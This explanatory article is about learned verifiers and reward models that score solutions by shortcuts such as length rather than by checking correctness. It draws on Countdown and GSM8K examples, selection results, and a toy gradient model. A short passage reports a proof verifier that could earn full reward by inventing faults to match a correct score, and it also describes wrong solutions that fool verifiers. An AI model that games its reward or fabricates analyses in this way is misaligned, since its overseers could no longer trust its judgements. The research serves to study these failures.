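# When a learned verifier follows a simple rule, such as preferring shorter solutions, instead of checking

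## What a learned verifier is and how it can score well without checking

A learned verifier is a model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score, usually the estimated probability that the solution is correct. Engineers most often use verifiers to select solutions. A language model, called the generator, writes several solutions to one problem, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Engineers also use the scores as rewards when they train a generator further. Both uses assume that the score depends on whether the solution is correct. A verifier can appear to meet that assumption when its score depends on something much simpler, such as the length of the solution.

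Countdown, a number puzzle common in this research, illustrates the problem. The solver gets a few whole numbers and a target, and must reach the target by basic arithmetic, using each number at most once. In this made-up example, the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 10, the target is 45, and a generator has sampled four attempted solutions, called candidates.

| Candidate | Working | Operations | Correct? |
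|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 5 = 15; 15 × 3 = 45 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 6 × 10 = 60; 5 × 3 = 15; 60 − 15 = 45 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 10 × 5 = 50; 50 + 6 = 56; 56 − 5 = 51; 51 − 6 = 45 | 4 | No, it uses 5 and 6 twice |
| D | 10 × 5 = 50; 50 − 3 = 47; 47 − 6 = 41; start again; 10 × 6 = 60; 60 − 5 = 55; 55 − 3 = 52 | 6 | No, it ends at 52 |

Suppose one verifier checks the arithmetic and another only counts tokens (the word fragments and symbols that a language model processes), giving shorter candidates higher scores. Both rank A best or tied for best. The token counter also ranks both correct candidates above both incorrect ones, so it would pass a stricter test on this problem too.

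Suppose candidate A instead reads 10 + 6 = 16; 16 × 3 = 45. A is wrong, because 16 × 3 is 48, but it is as long as before and still ends in 45. The verifier that reads the arithmetic now picks B, while the token counter still picks A.

A short program can decide every case in Countdown, so the puzzle itself doesn't need a learned verifier. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a program that tests whether every operation is arithmetically right, whether the working uses each input number at most once, and whether the last result equals the target. The altered A fails on arithmetic, C on reuse and D on the target. The puzzle is useful for research because checking every candidate exactly takes little computation, which makes a learned verifier's mistakes easy to count.

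### Training on final answers

The standard method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a generator briefly on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution only by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution.

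Labelling solutions by their final answer takes little effort, but the label doesn't depend on the working, so a solution that reaches the right number through a mistaken step counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that such cases occur. The fitting step then adjusts the model until its scores predict the labels, and the model can use any property of the text that helps with the prediction.

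In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers might often be using "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of examining solutions more thoroughly, though they didn't identify the heuristics. They inferred this because a large generator with a small verifier worked significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. In another experiment, accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which a wider search eventually finds. A verifier that did check solutions but made occasional errors could show the same decline, so the experiment supports their suspicion but doesn't settle it.

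### One score, a score per step, or a written judgement

Cobbe and colleagues built what is now called an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution. (The older term "reward model" comes from using such scores as rewards in training.) Their preferred version made a prediction after every token, but each prediction was still labeled by whether the final answer was correct.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. This lowers the scores of longer solutions even when their steps are equally sound. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while thirty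 give 0.55. Process supervision still selected correct solutions more often than outcome supervision in their experiments. They also trained outcome models on labels from a strong process model, and these did noticeably better than outcome models trained on final-answer labels. They attributed the difference to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

A generative verifier is a language model that gives its judgement in words. In the simplest form, introduced in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the model answers whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". In the fuller form, the model first writes out an examination of the steps. In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution takes the discount from a single $10, overlooking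 the word "each". A conventional scoring verifier gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote out the correct price of the bundle, $16, and its score averaged 0.0015 over repeated judgements.

No single design is best in every subject area. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained outcome and process models, each in a scoring and a generative version, under a common protocol. In mathematics, the scoring process model outperformed the scoring outcome model, as in earlier work. Across 14 subject areas, that advantage disappeared, and the generative outcome model was the most reliable of the four.

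Developers have also moved on from the 2021 recipe in other ways. They no longer use a learned verifier for much reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards on its own outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how most open reasoning models now get their reward from a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. Such a program needs an answer key or a test suite, which a deployed system usually lacks when it faces a new question. In that case, some systems prompt a general-purpose model to judge solutions, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied across 37 models. A model prompted in this way is not a learned verifier in the sense used here, because nobody has trained it on labelled solutions.

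Developers who still train verifiers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) earns +1 when its verdict matches the correctness label and −1 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare. The verifier describes the faults it finds, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward is higher the closer that score is to the one a human expert gave.

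A verifier may write an analysis of a solution without really checking it. Shao and colleagues point out that their verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. They added a second model to grade the analyses, and the average grade it gave rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Anyone who measured only the scores would have missed both the original defect and the improvement. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a clearer example, from a model with no verifier training. A solution to a counting problem gives 54 where the answer is 48. The model correctly judges the solution "incorrect", but in its explanation it recalculates 54 and concludes that the solution was correct after all.

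*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that rewarding a generative verifier only for its final verdict also improved its judgements of individual steps. The paper's argument depends on the verdict being hard to predict without examining the steps, which is no longer true when a cue such as length predicts it.

### Best-of-N selection and mixed prompts

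The usual test of a verifier is best-of-N selection, which samples N candidates for a problem and returns the one the verifier scores highest. Selection accuracy is the share of problems on which the returned candidate is correct. Its meaning depends heavily on which problems are counted.

If a problem's N candidates are all correct or all wrong, every verifier gets the same result. Only a mixed prompt, a problem whose candidates include at least one correct and one incorrect solution, can show whether one verifier selects better than another. Let *a* be the share of problems with only correct candidates, *m* the share of mixed prompts, and *s* the selection accuracy on mixed prompts. Accuracy over all problems is then *a* + *ms*. With *a* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.3, a verifier that is right on 90% of mixed prompts reaches 0.87 overall, while one that guesses at random and is right on half of them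 reaches 0.75, so a gap of 40 percentage points on mixed prompts shrinks to 12 overall.

Dropping only the problems with no correct candidate does not fix this. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) reports a selection efficiency, which divides the share of correct choices by the share of problems with any correct candidate. In the invented case above, the coin-flipper's efficiency would be 0.83, because problems with only correct candidates still raise its score. Selection accuracy below therefore refers to mixed prompts unless otherwise stated. Unmixed prompts cannot show how well a verifier chooses among candidates, but they can show whether its scores are too high or too low in absolute terms, which matters when a system accepts any solution above a threshold.

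Similarly, the most common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models compares each response with others to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi note that a group in which every response earns the same reward provides no learning signal.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reports selection results on mixed prompts and, unusually, compares the verifier with picking the shortest candidate. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, further trained on each task, and N was 32. The verifier is a second language model that learned to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the problem and the answer. It scores a candidate by the average probability per token that it assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the answer the candidate reached.

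| Selection method | Countdown (3,483 mixed prompts) | GSM8K (472 mixed prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Korman's verifier | 0.969 | 0.765 |
| Shortest candidate | 0.869 | 0.699 |
| Most common answer | 0.753 | 0.754 |
| Random choice | 0.561 | 0.638 |

On Countdown, picking the shortest candidate is right 87% of the time and easily beats a majority vote, because failed attempts at the puzzle tend to run long. Someone who trained a verifier that scored 87% and compared it only with random selection would probably conclude that it worked well, even though counting tokens would have done as well. Korman's verifier scores ten points higher, so it must use more than length. The extra ten points could come from reading the arithmetic or from combining length with other surface features, and selection accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. On GSM8K, picking the shortest candidate is only six points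 better than picking at random, and the verifier's small lead over the majority vote is within noise.

A verifier can also do well on other measures and still select poorly. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies verifiers for translations of problems into a formal language. On the paper's benchmark, its best verifier scored 0.96 at separating good translations from bad ones, where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. When the same verifier chose from mixed pools of eight candidates, it picked a correct one 64% of the time, against 58% for random choice. Such a gap can arise when a measure combines candidates from many problems, because a verifier can then raise its result just by giving higher scores to candidates for easier problems.

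### Shortcut, length rule and checking

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. The length rule, which prefers the shortest candidate, is one example. Another is the rule "the last number is 45" in the first version of the Countdown example. It accepts A, B and C and rejects D, so it predicts the label fairly well while ignoring almost all the arithmetic. Generative verifiers can learn shortcuts too. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists learning spurious correlations among the known weaknesses of generative verifiers trained by simple imitation of written critiques.

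Checking means scoring a candidate by whether its steps and its answer satisfy the problem. No one can read this directly off a trained network, so it is more useful to define checking by behaviour. A verifier checks if its score changes when correctness changes and stays the same when only the surface form changes. The alteration to candidate A tests the first condition. It made a correct solution wrong without changing its length, so a checking verifier's score should fall sharply, while a pure length rule gives the same score as before. Adding a true but needless remark to candidate B, such as "15 is less than 60", tests the second condition. The solution becomes longer but no less correct, so a checking verifier's score should hardly change, while the length rule's score drops.

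Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier can meet either one alone without checking. A verifier that gave every candidate 0.7 would keep the same score when the wording changed, and one that changed its score after every edit would also change it when the edit introduced an error.

Checking in this sense is stricter than agreeing with the training labels, because a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step has a positive label but should still get a low score. A verifier can also check only partly, for example by catching bad multiplication but missing the reuse of a number. Whether it checks can change during training, so a network that relies on length early on might check later, as in the delayed improvement known as grokking.

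The altered A and the untouched B form an exception, which here means a pair of candidates in which the shorter one is wrong. An exception can affect selection accuracy only when it includes the shortest of all the candidates. In Korman's Countdown data, the shortest candidate was wrong on about 13% of mixed prompts. On the other 87%, the length rule and a perfect checker would both have returned a correct solution.

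## Where the link between length and correctness comes from

Picking the shortest candidate was right on 87% of mixed prompts in Korman's Countdown problems, but that result comes from one small generator and one number puzzle. The same rule works for much larger models on competition mathematics. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For each question, they compared three answers: the one with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. The questions came from three mathematics competitions, with 30 questions each, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

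| Generator | Maths, longest | Maths, random | Maths, shortest | GPQA, random | GPQA, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 28.9 | 47.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7 | 68.9 | 71.1 | 63.7 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 58.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

These percentages cover all questions, including those where all 20 answers were right or all were wrong, so the gaps must be larger on questions with both right and wrong answers. Hassid and colleagues excluded answers whose reasoning hit the token limit, so truncated answers don't explain the gaps. Results for single competitions are less consistent. In one, QwQ-32B's shortest answers were right 66.7% of the time, against 72.3% for random ones, though that difference is less than two of the 30 questions.

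Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, ran a similar comparison with five samples per problem, on 400 past questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On AIME, picking the shortest solution raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 85.0% to 89.0%, and picking the longest lowered it to 78.2%. Two other models gained three to four points by picking the shortest. A majority vote beat the shortest solution by at most one point. The rule helped little on the programming problems, where the three models' scores changed by +2.7, −0.3 and +0.9 points.

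### Differences between problems and within one problem

Generators write more on hard problems and also fail more often on them. Across a whole dataset, longer solutions are therefore wrong more often, even if length doesn't predict which attempts at a given problem are correct. Best-of-N selection can't use that link because it compares candidates for the same problem. Each candidate's length is the average length for its problem plus a deviation. The average is the same for every candidate, so only the deviations can help a verifier choose.

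Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics questions into thirds by each model's success rate. Nemotron's correct answers averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 12,400 on the hardest, while its wrong answers averaged 11,100 and 16,800. Wrong answers were longer in each third, but correct answers to the hardest questions were longer on average than wrong answers to the easiest. A verifier that rejected everything above a fixed length would therefore reject correct answers to hard questions and accept wrong answers to easy ones.

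Each third still contains easier and harder questions, so this comparison doesn't fully control for difficulty. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, controlled for it by comparing solutions to the same question. They sampled five solutions per question from six reasoning models and kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each question they calculated the average length of the correct solutions and of the incorrect ones, then averaged each over all questions. Correct solutions were shorter on average for every model on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. The gap was larger for weaker models.

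Longer answers can be wrong more often on average across a benchmark, but not in every group of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, Hassid and colleagues found that wrong answers were clearly longer than correct ones in the middle third of questions by difficulty. In the hardest third, correct answers were slightly longer for three of the four models (7,100 tokens against 6,900 for Nemotron), and the fourth showed no difference. The easiest third contained no wrong answers, so every question with both correct and wrong answers came from the other two thirds. Someone who pooled the whole benchmark would find that longer answers are more often wrong, and would overestimate how much length helps on the questions where selection is hardest.

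The same problem affects a common way of reporting the link. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well length separates correct from incorrect answers for eight models on five benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, the lowest score was 0.757 and the highest 0.965. Multiple-choice questions gave lower scores, between 0.521 and 0.798. Althoubi attributes the high scores to the wide range of difficulty in competition mathematics, because length varies with difficulty. If so, a good part of a high score like 0.965 comes from telling hard problems from easy ones, which doesn't help a verifier choose among 20 answers to one problem.

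### Why failed attempts run long

Candidate D in the Countdown example tried one sequence of operations, missed the target, started again and missed again. If a solver stops when it reaches the target, its failed solutions will tend to be longer, even if length has no effect on its chances. Suppose each attempt within a solution has a 30% chance of reaching the target, and the solver stops at the first success or after six attempts. Solutions that succeed then contain about 2.5 attempts on average, while solutions that fail always contain six. The sixth attempt is as likely to work as the first, but the solver reaches it only after five failures.

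This explanation applies only when the generator can check whether it has succeeded. In Countdown it can compare its result with the target, but in a word problem it usually can't tell a wrong total from a right one, so a mistaken solution can end as early as a correct one. This may be why choosing the shortest candidate beat choosing at random by 31 points on Korman's Countdown data and by only 6 on GSM8K.

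There is little direct evidence that reasoning length increases with the amount of search a model does. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studies logic puzzles with several valid solutions. It estimates the order in which a model searches, then counts the dead ends that a search in that order would reach before the first solution. Reasoning length rose with the number of dead ends, but the paper calls this weak evidence, and the result doesn't establish how the models compute their answers.

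Incorrect answers also tend to contain more words that signal a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". On the mathematics questions of Hassid and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used such words 95 times on average in a correct answer and 352 times in an incorrect one. But longer texts contain more of most words. For one model Althoubi studied, a count of hedging words separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, the score fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. When Hassid and colleagues compared answers of similar length, correct answers still contained fewer changes of direction in almost all cases, the exception being the largest model on mathematics. There is therefore some evidence that abandoned attempts are linked to incorrect answers beyond the effect of length, but the raw counts exaggerate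 the link.

Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zeng and colleagues took finished solutions to AIME problems, removed the final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue, up to 40 times. The models changed a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 10% of cases. QwQ and the smallest DeepSeek model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and their accuracy fell steadily with further revisions. The three other models improved at first and then fluctuated. The experiment shows that some extra text does harm, though a forced continuation isn't the same as a revision that a model starts itself.

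Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between length and correctness. Dinardi and colleagues point out that common methods for training reasoning models divide the reward by the length of the solution. A penalty of −1 for a failed solution then becomes −0.001 per token if the solution has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 if it has 10,000, so a model that can detect that it is failing could learn to keep writing. Their evidence for this is indirect. Of two correct solutions to the same problem, the longer one had more expressions of doubt per 100 words in 58% to 68% of cases, where 50% would mean no relation. They did not compare models trained with and without the division, which would test the explanation properly. Such training can't be the only cause, because among the eight models in Althoubi's study, length best predicted correctness on a set of competition problems for Gemma-3-27B,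 which has had no reasoning training.

Correct solutions can also be long because the generator kept going after it reached the answer, which is one source of exceptions to the length rule. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) records the step at which the correct answer first appears in a solution and finds that over half of the samples contain many further steps that add nothing.

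### Comparing solutions that follow the same plan

If failed searches produce the link, it should weaken among solutions that take the same approach. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this with 25 models. They sampled each model many times on the same question and looked for pairs of unedited solutions in which one was at least one and a half times as long as the other but followed the same plan. They masked all the numbers before a language model judged whether the plans matched, so that it could not simply compare answers.

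Before this pairing, longer solutions tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in its thinking mode. Among the same-plan pairs, the link nearly disappeared. Across thirteen independently trained reasoning models, the longer solution was correct only 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a 95% interval from 1.0 point less to no difference. Because the result depends on judging whether two plans match, Wang and Reid repeated that step with a stronger model as judge, and the estimate changed only slightly, to 0.7 points.

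One figure is a correlation and the other is a difference in accuracy, so together they don't show what fraction of the link the plan explains. They do show that a solution with 50% more tokens is about as likely to be right as the shorter one if both follow the same plan. The pairing excludes cases in which a model abandoned one approach and tried another, and the link comes from those cases according to the failed-search explanation.

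Length is therefore a sign of a failed attempt, not the cause of the failure. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding that forced revisions did harm, because the harm came from the model replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Wang and Reid also examined what the extra tokens contained. Restating and elaborating made no difference to which solution in a pair was right. Extra text that checked a result, for instance by substituting it back into the problem, was more common when the longer solution was right.

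One result seems to suggest that brevity itself improves correctness. Hassid and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten sampled solutions to each of 1,000 questions, and it scored 57.9% on the mathematics competitions. Training on random samples gave 56.3%, and training on the longest gave 56.0%. But the shortest samples are also more often correct, so the small gain may come from training on more correct solutions rather than shorter ones.

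Length is an unreliable cue for a verifier because its link to correctness comes from the generator's habits, which can change while the meaning of "correct" stays the same. If the generator of candidate D had deleted its first failed attempt, D would have three operations, the same number as the correct candidate B. D would still end at 52, but a rule based on length could no longer distinguish it from B.

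### When longer answers score higher

For years, the better-known length problem in reward models was a preference for long answers. It arose in models trained on labels that record which of two answers someone liked better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets: one with human judgements, one with votes from a technical question-and-answer site, and one with preferences generated by another model. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the labels only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. The reward models trained on these labels followed length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

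Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length and used it to train a generator. On the human-judged data, its answers beat the original generator's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a generator trained with the real reward model. Results on the other two datasets were similarly close. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human annotators and may themselves favour length, so the experiment doesn't prove that people would have rated the two generators equally.

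Developers have since tried to train this preference out, and some newer reward models err in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K problems. For each problem, they took a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), and had a language model rewrite the correct one at 477 words. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would prefer the correct solution equally often at either length. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution in each version. The last column gives the correlation between score and length among 64 unedited candidates for the same problem.

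| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution, short version (%) | Prefers the correct solution, long version (%) | Score–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | +0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | +0.030 |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but appeared to do well when the correct solution was longer. The four newer models did worse when it was longer. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates long from short solutions in the models' internal activations, AllenAI-Llama-8B recovered from 56.2% to 75.5% on the long versions and hardly changed on the short ones. This suggests that length, rather than any mistakes introduced by the rewriting, caused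 most of the drop.

The finding is less alarming for selection, because the last column shows that the newer models' scores were almost unrelated to length among ordinary candidates, whose lengths differ much less than 171 and 477 words. Across the answers in RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of prompt, the same models' scores rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. A reward model can therefore give higher scores to longer answers across prompts, show almost no relation within a prompt, and still penalise a solution that someone has made much longer. Fein and colleagues argue that the correlation within each prompt is the relevant one for best-of-N selection. They also tested an existing correction that had nearly eliminated the correlation across prompts on a set of open-ended requests. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.10 before the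 correction and 0.12 after it.

The direction of the link can also depend on the generator. In Wang and Reid's same-plan pairs on GSM8K, the longer solution from Mistral-7B, which has no reasoning training, was correct 7.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. A verifier that had learned to prefer short solutions from a reasoning model's competition answers would tend to pick the wrong solution from those pairs. Changing the task can also weaken the link. When Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks, length became less informative for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, and for six of them its drop was larger than that of any other signal. A verifier that follows length can therefore score well on held-out problems when the solutions come from the generator it was trained on, then lose that accuracy when an engineer uses it with a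 different generator.

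## Why training finds the simple rule before it finds checking

On the same data, checking would work better than the length rule, because a verifier that checks also gets the exceptions to that rule right. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which lowers its loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the labels. Whether the network learns the length rule or checking first depends on how much each lowers the loss in the early steps.

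### A model with two features

The following illustrative model is simple enough to solve by hand and doesn't describe any real verifier. Each training pair has one correct and one incorrect candidate for the same problem. The verifier scores each candidate by adding two features, brevity with weight *a* and checking with weight *b*. Let *m* be the correct candidate's score minus the incorrect candidate's. Checking adds *b* to *m* on every pair. Brevity adds *a* on ordinary pairs, a share *p* of the total, where the correct candidate is shorter. It subtracts *a* on the exceptions, where the correct candidate is longer. So *m* is *a* + *b* on ordinary pairs and *b* − *a* on exceptions.

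The pairwise logistic loss turns the lead, *m*, into a probability that the verifier has ordered the pair correctly, 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Before training, both weights are zero, so every pair gets a probability of 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses the same loss to train a reward model.

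The gradient on a weight is the rate at which the loss falls as the weight grows. As the lead on a pair grows, this loss falls at a rate equal to the probability the verifier gives to the wrong order. Checking raises the lead equally on every pair, so the gradient on *b* is the average of these probabilities, which is 0.5 at the start of training.

Suppose training fits length and leaves *b* at zero. Let *P* be the probability that the verifier gives to the shorter candidate. The average loss is −*p* ln *P* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *P*), and setting its derivative to zero gives *P* = *p*, or *a* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.8, the trained verifier gives the shorter candidate a probability of 80%. Substituting *p* for *P* shows that the remaining loss is the entropy of *p*, which is 0.500 nats here (units of information based on natural logarithms).

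Ordinary pairs now each have a wrong-order probability of 1 − *p* and make up a share *p* of the data, so together they contribute *p*(1 − *p*) to the gradient on checking. Exceptions each have a wrong-order probability of *p* and make up a share 1 − *p*, so together they contribute the same amount. The total gradient on checking has fallen from 0.5 to 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of pairs where the shorter is correct (*p*) | Loss after fitting length | Gradient left on checking | Part from exceptions |
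|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single exception pulls *p*/(1 − *p*) times as hard as a single ordinary pair, 4 times at *p* = 0.8 and 19 times at 0.95, but exceptions are rarer by the same factor. With no exceptions at all, the weight on length can grow until the loss is as close to zero as one likes, and nothing remains for checking to improve. (Developers can change *p* through the incorrect candidates they choose to train on.)

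At *p* = 0.8, though, almost two thirds of the original gradient remains, so the loss of gradient can't be the main reason a verifier would neglect checking on such data. The model also doesn't explain why training fits length first. The initial gradient on length is *p* × 0.5 − (1 − *p*) × 0.5, which is 0.3 at *p* = 0.8, less than the 0.5 on checking. If both features were available to the network from the start, checking would grow faster from the first step. The derivation assumed that length comes first, so the reason must be something the model leaves out.

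### How easily a network can compute each feature

A language model receives the position of every token, so finding a candidate's length takes little further computation. Checking takes several steps. To detect that candidate C in the Countdown example used 5 twice, a verifier has to pick out the inputs of each arithmetic operation, separate the original numbers from intermediate results, and compare the originals with the list in the problem. A network that has learned only one of these steps predicts the labels hardly better than before, so training does little to strengthen that step. Some partial checks do help on their own, such as comparing the last result with the target, and a network will probably learn those earlier.

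Suppose instead that checking needs three operations and its weight *b* is the product of three weights, each starting at 0.1. The gradient on any one of them is the product of the other two times the old gradient, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gradient on length is still 0.3, sixty times larger. Once training has fitted length at *p* = 0.8, the gradient on each of the three weights drops to 0.0032, and at *p* = 0.95 to 0.00095. The reduction by 2*p*(1 − *p*) matters more here because the gradient was already tiny.

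Researchers often assume this difference in difficulty instead of measuring it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), for example, assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn than chains of reasoning, on the grounds that shallow cues often reveal a shortcut while reasoning combines many steps.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested the idea by separating two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two hidden features, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They placed each feature along its own random direction in an input of 100 numbers, and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its signal. Because some use of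 the shortcut is reasonable when both features carry information, they compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This excess reliance grew with network depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. The result also held for images in which the features were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive.

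In these terms, length is the more available feature for a verifier, and checking is the more predictive one. Availability and predictiveness may be harder to separate outside a designed experiment. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from how a network learns, and found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. By that measure, a higher *p* makes length both more available and more predictive.

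Length is also rarely the only simple cue. *CoLD* (2025) attributes the length bias of process reward models for mathematics to both the number of tokens and style, such as redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models in general as relying on several correlated cues at once. The relevant *p* is then the accuracy of all the simple cues combined. If length alone is right on 80% of pairs and length with style is right on 95%, the gradient left for checking is 0.095 instead of 0.32.

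### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple functions. For some years researchers mostly saw it as an advantage, because a simple function is less likely to fit noise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also lead a network to ignore a useful feature. In one experiment, they joined two pictures into each image. A handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 always came with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random made no difference to their output, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could tell them apart 95.4% of the time.

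Another of their experiments is closer to the length rule, because the simple feature was sometimes wrong. Each input had 50 numbers. One of them predicted the label 95% of the time with a single cut-off. Each of the others predicted it perfectly, but only with six cut-offs, which divided its range into seven bands with alternating labels. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy, but networks trained with it relied on it alone and stayed at about 95%. Changing the learning rate, batch size and other settings didn't help.

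The networks in that experiment reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data, more than they could have reached with the simple feature alone. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in some other way, and since they did not use the banded features, they had presumably memorised them. The two-feature model does not include memorisation. In that model, the exceptions supply half of the remaining gradient on checking, and this gradient lasts until the verifier checks. A real network can also remove it by memorising the exceptions, and its training loss is then as low as if it had learned to check.

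Later work has found the same order of learning in language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for simplicity bias in transformers, the networks behind language models. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that language models first learn how common each word is, and that a part of the network that predicts each word from the previous one forms early in training. It also raises the possibility that networks instead favour the most frequent patterns, and simple patterns happen to be common.

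For a verifier, both explanations predict the same order. Length can be compared in every pair, while any particular mistake, such as using a number twice, appears in only some of the incorrect candidates. The explanations differ on the remedy. If frequency determines the order, more examples of a rare mistake should help, even though the check for it is no simpler. An experiment by Huang and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, gives the frequency explanation some support. They mixed tasks of different frequency and complexity, and only sufficiently large models learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the data. In small models, training on the common tasks erased what the model had just learned from a rare example before the next one appeared.

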